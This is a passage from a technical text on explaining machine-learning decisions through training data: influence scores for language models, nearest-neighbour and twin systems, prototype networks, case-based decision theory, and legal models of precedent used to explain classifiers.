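An influence score can explain an output only if the high-scoring cases taught the network what it needed to produce that output. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues took four points of English grammar and, for each, trained one language model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the construction. They gave both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full text preferred the correct sentence, they concluded that it had learned the difference from the removed sentences, and checked whether those sentences received high influence scores.

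The models had the same design as GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers scored a sample of 5 million sentences by how much more each one supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The three columns on the right show what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction, for the largest models:

| Construction | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy after removal | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
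|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are few", not "There are all" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. In the paper's own figures, gradient similarity did much better than TrackStar on the last construction, although the paper calls gradient similarity consistently the weakest method.

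These percentages are imprecise. In a hand check of the filter for the last construction, only 62% of the sentences it picked out contained the construction, and it missed 38% of the sentences that did contain it. Chance also affected which test pairs counted. The full model got 354 reflexive pairs right that the other model got wrong, but it also got 103 wrong that the other model got right. The researchers trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so some of the 354 differences probably had nothing to do with the removed sentences.

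Using sentence pairs also made the task easier than explaining an ordinary output, because someone who asks why a model wrote "himself" may have no suitable wrong answer to compare it with. When the researchers scored sentences only by their support for the correct answer, the results for the last two constructions stayed similar, but those for reflexives and words like "anymore" became much worse.

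To study facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question, and it had learned 20.5% of them. They then removed every sentence that contained both names of a learned fact. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it without the other name. A model trained on the remaining text still knew 17.3% of the facts.

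The second model still learned 398 of the 659 facts that the full model had learned. The filter may have missed some sentences because they used other forms of the names. Even so, learning these 398 facts does not seem to have required the sentences that stated them most directly.

The researchers tested the influence scores on the 261 facts that the second model had lost. TrackStar did best, with both names appearing in 26% of its ten highest-scoring sentences, and K-FAC was close behind. In K-FAC's results, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. The low scores may also partly reflect a strict definition of success. The researchers had removed many sentences with only one name too, so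 some of those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact.

### Why word matching sometimes wins

The usual baseline in these tests is BM25, a search method from the 1990s that ranks documents by how many words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 often finds the expected documents better than gradient methods do, but its scores can't measure influence. It doesn't use the network, so it would return the same documents for a network that had never learned from them.

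In the grammar tests, BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, against 30% for K-FAC. The two sentences in each pair differed only in a word such as "himself", and the researchers had defined the construction by those same words, so BM25 only had to match the word. BM25 roughly tied with the best gradient method on question order but did worse on the other two constructions. It also did worse on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" left only the word "France" to match, so a sentence that mentioned France without Paris scored about as well as one that mentioned both. When the researchers used only the correct sentence as the query, BM25 improved substantially.

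Earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether BM25 was better, but they differed in too many ways to tell why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that changes one property of the training data at a time, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, on invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. The model had not seen these facts before, so it could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. The researchers varied the number of facts, the number of documents about each fact, and whether the data included *distractors*, which are irrelevant documents with the same wording as the test questions.

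The gradient methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, found a smaller share of the right documents when more documents repeated each fact, but the number of facts made little difference. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and TRAK's fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because names like f2 appeared only in relevant documents.

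Yu and colleagues traced the gradient methods' failures to two causes. First, a document's score is an average over all its tokens, but only a few of them carry the fact. Second, the usual loss gives very little weight to tokens the model already predicts with high probability. If p is the probability the model assigns to the right token, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 when the model assigns a 99% probability to f2 returning v2, but 0.8 for a token with a 20% probability. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute less to the score as the model learns the fact better.

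Using the negative log-odds as the loss removes the factor 1 − p, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document removes most of the noise. In one test with distractors, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. It found 30% with the token averaging alone, 35% with the new loss alone and 100% with both.

These results measure whether a method finds documents that state a fact, not whether it finds documents whose removal would change the answer. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one will probably change nothing, so a method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly could score badly. Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. When they removed the largest number of documents, changing the loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using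 both remedies increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is stronger evidence that the new scores identify documents the model relied on.

Word matching does worse when the influence is stylistic. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of a model to make a generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies.

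The methods were compared by giving the original model one more training step on the passages each method ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the generated sentence changed. For Wikipedia, training on the passage BM25 ranked first changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for DABGO and 4% for TrackStar. For the literary texts, training on the top 20 passages changed it by 104% with BM25 and 471% with DABGO. The likely reason for the different results on the two kinds of text is that a factual sentence shares rare words with its source, while an author's style is spread over many passages that need not share any particular words.

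The measure may favor DABGO, since both train the model a little further and check what changes. The researchers also retrained the literary model without the top-ranked passages, and the loss on the generated sentences rose most when they removed DABGO's choices. This supports DABGO's ranking, but retraining was practical for only four sentences.

### Different methods cite different cases

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) directly compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the network's internal activity, text similarity as measured by a separate model, or shared words. They applied all 12 to 35 fine-tuned language models covering five tasks, with 1,000 training documents for each model.

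Methods of the same type often agreed about which of two documents mattered more, but methods of different types rarely did. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predicted another method's choice, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Among pairs of different types, only the pairing of word matching with text similarity exceeded 65%. BM25, a word-matching method, often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions, which had little to do with the task.

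A developer could therefore switch methods to show a very different set of "influential" cases for the same output. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit this by choosing the method that gives the answer they want. The comparison doesn't establish which method is right because it did not include retraining. Even agreement between the methods would not have shown that they were right, since similar methods can make the same mistake.

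### Chance, groups and indirect evidence

Retraining is the standard for judging these scores, but its results vary by chance. Networks start from random weights and see their cases in random order, so training twice on identical data gives two different networks. If the lender retrained on all its borrowers ten times, Erin's probability of refusal might range from 0.83 to 0.93. If a single network trained without one borrower then gave her 0.84, the lender couldn't tell whether leaving out that borrower had any effect.

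Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole range of results across training runs with and without a case, which can reveal effects that an average would hide. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one point changed the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between training runs.

The effect of removing a group of cases can also differ from the sum of their individual effects. In the example of 1, 2 and 9, removing the 1 raises the mean by 1.5 and removing the 9 lowers it by 2.5. These changes add up to −1, but removing both numbers leaves only the 2, which lowers the mean by 2. When two cases are duplicates, removing either one alone may change nothing, as with GenEth's rules. Influence functions normally estimate a group's effect by adding up individual scores, so they can't detect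 this dependence.

A network learns partly from cases that never show the behavior directly. In the grammar tests, sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" were among the top-scoring cases for "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the high-scoring sentences without the target construction were related to it in similar ways. They also cite a study by Dai and colleagues, which found that across 15 grammatical constructions, removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. A reader might dismiss an indirect sentence as irrelevant even if it helped the model learn.

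Finding cases related to a behavior is also easier than predicting what would happen without them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. One supposedly helpful example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer declining to give one. The researchers selected 2.5% of the examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction.

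Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better. When the researchers replaced those answers with refusals, the models refused more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. The scores had therefore identified examples that could change the behavior. But the models were learning from new answers, so this does not show that the original answers had caused the behavior, as an explanation would have to claim.

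The lender could check such a claim before making it to Erin. It could remove the top-ranked borrowers from the training data as a group, retrain the network several times, and compare the results with those from networks trained without random groups of the same size. If removing the top-ranked borrowers lowers her probability of refusal clearly more than removing random groups does, the lender has good reason to say that those borrowers contributed to the decision. If not, the ranking may be wrong, or the network may have learned about missed payments from so many borrowers that no short list could account for her refusal.

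## Explaining a decision by similar cases

The lender could instead look for past borrowers who resemble Erin, which takes much less computing than estimating influence. But a similar case need not have influenced the decision. Suppose Grace's record matches Erin's in every detail, but the lender added it to its files after training the network. Her record had no effect on the refusal. Hugo had low debts, missed a payment and still repaid. His record is much less like Erin's, but training on it may have made the network penalize missed payments slightly less.

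Similarity can help identify which training cases influenced a decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a search for training labels whose change would alter a prediction. The method treats two inputs as similar if they switch most of the same neurons on and off, and uses this similarity to choose which labels to try changing.

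### Nearest neighbors and twin systems

A *k-nearest-neighbor* classifier stores its training cases and decides by a vote among the *k* cases closest to the new one. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) writes the vote as a sum, with each of these cases adding +1 or −1 depending on its label. If two of Erin's three nearest borrowers defaulted and one repaid, the total is +1, which means refusal. Listing the three borrowers is a faithful explanation because only their cases counted in the vote. But removing one of the defaulters might not change the result, since the fourth-nearest borrower would be counted instead and might also have defaulted.

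A *twin system* can supply similar cases to explain the decisions of a neural network, which doesn't decide by a vote among such cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, define a twin system as a network that makes the predictions, paired with a separate case-based reasoner that explains them using the same dataset. The reasoner measures similarity using feature weights taken from the network. To explain a predicted house price, it would retrieve houses that are similar in the features the network weights most heavily, along with their prices. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 different twin systems, the earliest from 1999.

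One early way to get the weights, called *sensitivity*, sets a feature to zero in every training case and averages how much the network's output changes. For Erin's lender, whose network uses only missed payments, setting them to zero would reverse 330 of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example. This gives missed payments a weight of 0.33 and the debt ratio a weight of 0.

These weights change which borrower the lender shows Erin, who has a ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment. Count each missed payment, and each 0.10 of debt ratio, as one unit of distance:

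| Past borrower | Distance with equal weights | Distance with the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.40, no missed payment, repaid | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ratio 0.25, one missed payment, defaulted | 1.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the lender would explain a refusal by citing someone who repaid.

A single set of weights can be wrong for some applicants. At Frank's lender, the debt ratio doesn't matter for applicants who missed a payment, but it decides the outcome for those with a new job and a clean record. Keane and Kenny report that calculating weights separately for each new case worked much better in an early comparison.

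Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, tested several methods and found that their own, COLE, performed best. COLE compares cases by their *contributions*. A contribution is a neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the predicted class (*Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, 2021). Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 for Erin, and their connections to "refuse" have weights of 0.1 and 2. Her contributions are then 0.3 and 2. If one borrower has activations of 3 and 0 and another has 1 and 1, the first is closer to Erin by activations. But the first borrower's contributions are 0.3 and 0, and the second's are 0.1 and 2, so the second is much closer by contributions.

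When a network makes a mistake, the best case to show depends on the purpose. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* gives the example of a handwritten 6 that a network misclassified as a 1. The twin retrieves a similar-looking 1, which helps explain the error. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) instead proposes showing examples that better represent the predicted class. The 6 would look out of place next to three ordinary 1s, so a person would be more likely to notice the error.

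The network did not retrieve these cases when it decided. A good twin can show which cases the network treats alike, but not which ones it learned from.

### Networks that compare images with prototypes

A *prototype network* does use stored examples to compute its output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies an image in four steps:

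1. A neural network converts the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers.
2. It measures the distance *d* between each patch and each *prototype*, a stored list of the same length. The similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so a shorter distance gives a higher score.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest score in the image.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

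During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same species, so the network can show a picture of each prototype and where it found a match. For one clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

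The patch in the explanation was therefore used in the calculation, unlike a twin's neighbors. But that doesn't show how much the patch's source photograph influenced the decision. The program had already learned the prototype from many images before replacing it with the patch. Without that photograph, the program would have used the next-closest patch, perhaps with almost the same result.

Some newer methods add prototype explanations to a trained classifier. *OPAL* (2026) describes two that do this without changing the classifier's predictions. These methods don't require training a special network, but their prototypes describe a classifier that already made its predictions without them.

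### Similar to the network, but not to a person

Saying "this looks like that" explains a decision only if people can see the likeness. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can be higher or lower than people would give. In one experiment, the researchers changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach with a high score, but still named the right species.

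In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a difference that could easily arise by accident if a dataset came from several sources. After training the network on these images, they gave it compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test images. The two versions looked alike to people, but the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed ones. The network had evidently relied partly on traces of the compression, yet its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

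Later work has not closed this gap. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, describes a bird classifier that gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look different to a person. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier that was 85% accurate with prototypes taken from pictures of cars. A single prototype can also mix several visual concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to split such prototypes into separate ones.

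### How many prototypes a decision needs

ProtoPNet's explanations show a fixed number of the highest-scoring prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether these are enough to guarantee the decision, like the sufficient sets of inputs in abductive explanations. They illustrate the problem with a made-up network that distinguishes two kinds of penguin:

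| Prototype | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first image gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. If the network shows only the top prototype, the explanation is the royal beak. But the second image has the same top prototype with the same score, and the network classifies it as emperor by 137 points to 115.

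Adding the prototype with the second-highest score for the first image is enough to guarantee the decision. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, the closest possible result is 95 to 81 in favor of royal. The added prototype counts against the decision, but the explanation must include it to show that the evidence for an emperor was weak.

Real networks need far more prototypes for a guarantee. On six of seven datasets, they needed more than ten top prototypes on average, and ten is the usual number per class. When classifying car models, the network needed an average of about 12 when it was right and 141 when it was wrong, so a very long explanation may be a warning sign.

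Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to other designs. On the bird photographs, the average number of prototypes needed was:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net gives most prototypes no weight for a given class, so fewer could overturn the decision. But its advantage varies. On photographs of pets, the same procedure needed 131 prototypes for PIP-Net and 99 for ProtoPNet, although a procedure designed for PIP-Net needed only 30.

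### Rewriting a decision as a sum over cases

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for a case-based calculation in ordinary networks. They start from *case-based decision theory*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In this theory, a person rates an action by how well it turned out in past cases, giving more weight to more relevant cases. If rᵢ(a) is the *return* from action a in case i, and ωᵢ is that case's relevance, the action's score is the sum of ωᵢ × rᵢ(a) over all past cases. Relevance can be zero but never negative.

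To get a similar sum from a trained network, Yan and colleagues take the numbers in its last hidden layer, written φ(x) for an input x. For each action, they fit a linear model that predicts the returns in the training cases from these numbers. The fitted score for a new input is then exactly the sum of αᵢ(x) × rᵢ(a) over all training cases, with the coefficients

αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x).

Here G = ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is a table with one training case's φ in each row. The coefficients are the same for every action, so the *margin* between two actions is the sum, over all training cases, of each case's coefficient times the difference between its returns for the two actions.

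Suppose φ is a single number, with values of 1, 2 and −1 for three training cases and 1 for the new input. Then G = 1² + 2² + (−1)² = 6, and each coefficient is the case's φ divided by 6. If the first action did better than the second by 1 in the first two cases and worse by 1 in the third, the results are:

| Case | φ | Coefficient | Return difference | Contribution | Margin if refitted without the case |
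|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | +1 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | +1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1/6 | −1 | 1/6 | 3/5 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 2/3 for the first action. Case 3 supports that action because the action did worse there and the case's coefficient is negative. The arithmetic is valid, but in case-based decision theory it makes no sense to say that an action failed in a case with negative relevance. Yan and colleagues therefore interpret the coefficients as relevance only if none of them is negative.

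A case's contribution also differs from both its similarity to the new input and its influence. Case 1 has the same φ as the new input, but its coefficient is half that of case 2. Case 2 contributes the most support, yet removing it and refitting would raise the margin from 2/3 to 1, because the other two cases fit a line with a slope of 1 and case 2 lowers that slope. In an artificial task with 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues similarly found that removing the ten cases that contributed the most support and refitting barely changed the margin. They could not distinguish the effect from that of removing ten random cases.

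### Whether the sum matches the network

The sum describes the fitted model, which may choose a different action from the network. Yan and colleagues prove that both choose the same action if the fitted model's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than twice the largest difference between its scores and the network's. The factor of two is necessary because the network's score could be lower than the fitted model's for the top action and higher for the runner-up.

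In one example, a network chooses among low, medium and high bids in an electricity market. The fitted scores for these bids are 14.062, 6.068 and −2.596, and the network's are 13.908, 7.353 and −2.357. The fitted score for the low bid is 7.994 above the next highest. The fitted and network scores differ by at most 1.285 for any bid, so the low bid's lead can be at most twice that, or 2.57, smaller in the network's scores. The network must therefore also choose the low bid.

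They tested this condition on three tasks with small networks:

| Task | Same action overall | Inputs that met the condition | Same action on the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bids | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Loan approval, using census data | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Changes to credit, using card data | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The case-based interpretation did much worse. All 250 bidding inputs that Yan and colleagues checked had some negative coefficients, and about 44% of all the coefficients were negative. In the artificial task, where they had generated the returns with case-based decision theory, the fitted scores matched the network's almost perfectly, but every input they evaluated still had at least one negative coefficient.

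They also compared the bidding network with a separate rule that did follow the theory, using the 50 most similar training cases. The two chose the same bid 95.9% of the time, but their scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112. As with the lender's surrogate, the two could reach the same decision for different reasons.

A short list of cases can also mislead. For the low bid above, Yan and colleagues list three supporting and three opposing cases, which together contribute −0.70 and so favor the medium bid. The remaining cases, more than 13,000, contribute 8.70 and decide the outcome. A trader who saw only the six might conclude that the network's decision contradicted its evidence.

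The method would also be hard to apply to Erin's lender, because the formula needs a return for every action in every past case. Yan and colleagues constructed these returns for their experiments. A real lender knows whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

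## Binding a decision to precedents

The distance between two cases measures how much they differ, but not which side the differences favor. Suppose a past borrower defaulted and differs from Erin by only one missed payment. The default is a much stronger reason to refuse Erin if she missed one more payment than the borrower did than if she missed one fewer, yet the distance is the same either way. Researchers in AI and law therefore replaced distance with a logical test of whether the new case is at least as strong for one side as a case that side has already won.

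### Factors and the result model

The test relies on *factors*, features that always favor the same side. The idea comes from programs that generated arguments in American trade secrets cases, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential business information. HYPO, an early program by Rissland and Ashley, cited past cases for each side and pointed out how they differed from the new one. Its successor, CATO, used 26 factors, 13 for each side.

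*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma) uses six such factors and three cases. The names below come from *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021).

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Defendant used deception; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
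| *No Measures* | Defendant bribed an employee | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant |
| *Bribed* | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | New case |

The philosopher John Horty proposed two models of how precedents like these constrain later decisions. In the *result model*, a precedent forces a new case to go the same way if the new case has:

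- every factor that favored the precedent's winner, and
- no factor against that side that the precedent lacked.

Let W(c) be the factors in case c that favor the side that won the precedent, and L(c) the factors that favor the side that lost it. Precedent p forces the outcome of new case n if W(p) ⊆ W(n) and L(n) ⊆ L(p), where ⊆ means "is contained in". For example, suppose the defendant used deception and the plaintiff took security measures, which both favor the plaintiff, but the information was available elsewhere, which favors the defendant. The plaintiff must win, because the plaintiff in *Deceived* won with the same two favorable factors and one more factor against them than in this case.

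The court can decide *Bribed* for either side. *Deceived* doesn't force a win for the plaintiff, because *Bribed* involves no deception and does involve reverse engineering, which *Deceived* did not. Either difference would be enough. *No Measures* doesn't force a win for the defendant, because in *Bribed* the information was not available elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures.

The model also handles *dimensions*, which have more than two values, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret. The new case must then be at least as favorable as the precedent on every dimension.

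Learned rules often decide cases that precedents leave open. In the medication dilemma, notifying someone might have a benefit difference of 3, an autonomy difference of −2, and differences of 0 for harm and interaction. Under GenEth's benefit clause, the robot would notify, but the ethicist's verdicts don't settle the case, because the closest ones were to notify at a benefit difference of 4 and not to notify at 2.

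### The reason model

Under the result model, the winner may have needed every factor in their favor, but judges often give narrower reasons. Horty's *reason model* adds the rule that the earlier court relied on, such as "if the defendant used deception, the plaintiff wins". Such a rule can have exceptions. Canavotto explains in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* that by relying on the rule, the court ranks the rule's reason above any combination of the opposing factors in that case. Later courts must not contradict this ranking.

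Liu and colleagues assume that the court in *Deceived* relied only on the deception, and that the court in *No Measures* relied only on the plaintiff having told outsiders. In a new case, the defendant used deception, the plaintiff told outsiders, and no other factor is present. The result model leaves this case open because the plaintiff took no security measures. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win because the court in *Deceived* ranked deception above telling outsiders.

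The reason model can also restrict a court's reasons without settling the outcome. The court in *Bribed* can still find for either side, but it can't find for the plaintiff on the bribery alone, because the court in *No Measures* ranked telling outsiders above bribery. To find for the plaintiff, the *Bribed* court would have to rely at least partly on the security measures.

Bench-Capon uses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* to show why stated reasons matter. The court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade even though others could easily copy it. The recipe was also unique, but the court does not mention this in the passage Bench-Capon quotes. Under the result model, a defendant could set *Mason* aside in any case where the product was not unique. Under the reason model, *Mason* can support the narrower point that security measures may outweigh ease of copying.

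*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes how courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it to depend on facts the earlier court had not invoked. A court might avoid *Mason*, for example, by holding that its outcome had depended on the recipe's uniqueness. Mullins argues that this practice exposes the reason model to criticism.

### When precedents contradict each other

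Both models originally assumed that the precedents were consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, show what can happen when they are not:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Reverse engineering; told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Security measures; deception | Reverse engineering | Defendant |
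| 3 | Security measures; deception | Reverse engineering; told outsiders | New case |

The plaintiff won Case 1 but lost Case 2, even though Case 2 was stronger for the plaintiff. Case 3 has everything that favored the plaintiff in Case 1 and nothing new against the plaintiff, so under Case 1 the plaintiff must win. But it also has everything that favored the defendant in Case 2 and nothing new against the defendant, so under Case 2 the defendant must win.

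Lawyers can often settle such conflicts by looking at which court decided each case and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) proves that if two precedents force opposite outcomes in the same new case, each also conflicts with the other. The later court therefore departed from the earlier decision. If a higher court decided Case 2 after Case 1, it overruled Case 1, which no longer binds anyone. If a lower court decided Case 2 unaware of a binding Case 1, Case 2 does not bind.

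Canavotto develops another solution, suggested by Horty, in which a court may decide a case in any way that adds no new contradiction to those already in the precedents. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted. In Case 3, the court could find for the plaintiff because of the security measures, or for the defendant because of the reverse engineering, since each decision would repeat a ranking that a court has already made. It could not find for the plaintiff on the basis of the deception alone, because Case 2 ranked reverse engineering above deception and no precedent ranks them the other way.

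These solutions are hard to apply to ordinary training data. A lender's records have no hierarchy of courts, and they show whether a borrower repaid but not why, so there are no reasons to rank. Two borrowers with the same details may also have different outcomes because of luck, in which case neither record is a mistake.

### Explaining a classifier's output

Prakken and Ratsma use the result model to explain the output of a classifier whose workings are hidden. They need its training cases, the direction of each factor and the output itself. The method works as follows:

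1. Look for a past case that has the same outcome and forces the output. If there is one, cite it.
2. Otherwise, cite a "best" precedent, meaning one with the same outcome whose relevant differences from the new case are as few as possible. A precedent is not the best if another has only some of the same differences and no others.
3. List the differences that make the new case weaker than the precedent, and any past cases that went the other way.
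4. Answer each difference by arguing that another factor replaces it, that another factor cancels it out, or that it does not matter.

Suppose a classifier predicts that the plaintiff will win *Bribed*. The explanation cites *Deceived* and lists two differences: *Bribed* involves no deception, and it adds reverse engineering. Under the explanation, bribery can replace deception because both are improper ways to get a secret. Reverse engineering can replace the availability of the information elsewhere because both mean that others could have obtained it. With these replacements, *Deceived* would have the same factors as *Bribed* and would force the predicted outcome. This also answers *No Measures*, the precedent for the defendant.

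The method can defend any output, right or wrong, as long as a past case with the same outcome shares a factor favoring that outcome, because step 4 allows the reply that a difference does not matter without requiring support for it. If a precedent forces the opposite outcome, the explanation shows that accepting the output would contradict that precedent. Having an explanation is therefore not evidence that the output is right, and readers need to judge the assumptions the explanation depends on.

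Bench-Capon objects that the method leaves too much of this judgment to the reader. For *Bribed*, it also generates the argument that bribery cancels out reverse engineering, although bribery concerns how the defendant got the information and reverse engineering concerns whether it was secret. Bench-Capon would organize the explanation by legal issue. Nobody disputes that bribery is improper, so the explanation can omit the absence of deception and concentrate on whether the information was a trade secret, citing *Mason* on ease of copying.

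### How often a precedent forces the output

Prakken and Ratsma tested their method on descriptions of mushrooms labeled edible or poisonous, records of telephone customers who stayed or left, and applications to master's programs. They explained each case using all the others as possible precedents. For the last two datasets, they also explained the predictions of a trained classifier. A case counts as consistent below if no precedent forces the opposite of its actual outcome:

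| | Mushrooms | Telephone customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Actual outcome forced by a precedent | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Correct predictions forced by a precedent | – | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| Wrong predictions forced by a precedent | – | 93.5% | 68.8% |

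For the telephone customers, the method found a forcing precedent almost as often for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so citing a precedent gives hardly any reason to trust the prediction. For admissions, the lack of a forcing precedent is a more useful warning that a prediction may be wrong.

A company could also warn its staff when precedents contradict each other, because the customer classifier was less accurate on such cases. It scored 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on the others, on a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

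Because many precedents qualify as best, the choice of which one to cite is somewhat arbitrary. A company could pick the customer whose story sounds most persuasive, because the method doesn't rank the best precedents against each other.

The arguments about differences played a small part because most outcomes were forced. In samples of 500 cases from each dataset, 344 outcomes were not forced. For all but one of these, the method could defend at least one best precedent with features that made up for the differences. But it accepted any feature on which the new case was stronger, without checking whether that feature could sensibly make up for a difference. This test is easy to pass in two of the datasets, where each case has about 20 features.

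### Who supplies the factors

In trade secrets law, experts identified the factors and their directions. Prakken and Ratsma instead assigned directions by checking how each feature correlated with the outcome. This can go wrong when features depend on each other. In their example, purple mushrooms might be edible more often overall, even though the color is a sign of edibility only in large mushrooms. Other features, such as blood pressure, have no single direction, because both high and low values can indicate disease.

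In the mushroom data, 1.2% of the cases were inconsistent, even though several classifiers identified every mushroom correctly. The features therefore contain enough information to determine the label, so the inconsistencies probably came from the directions assigned to the features rather than from errors in the labels.

### Cases as arguments

*Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning* (AA-CBR) doesn't need directions. It treats each past case as an argument for its outcome and adds a default outcome for when no case applies. One case attacks another if:

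- they have opposite outcomes;
- the attacker has all the other case's features, and usually more; and
- no case with the attacker's outcome lies between them, with more features than the attacked case and fewer than the attacker.

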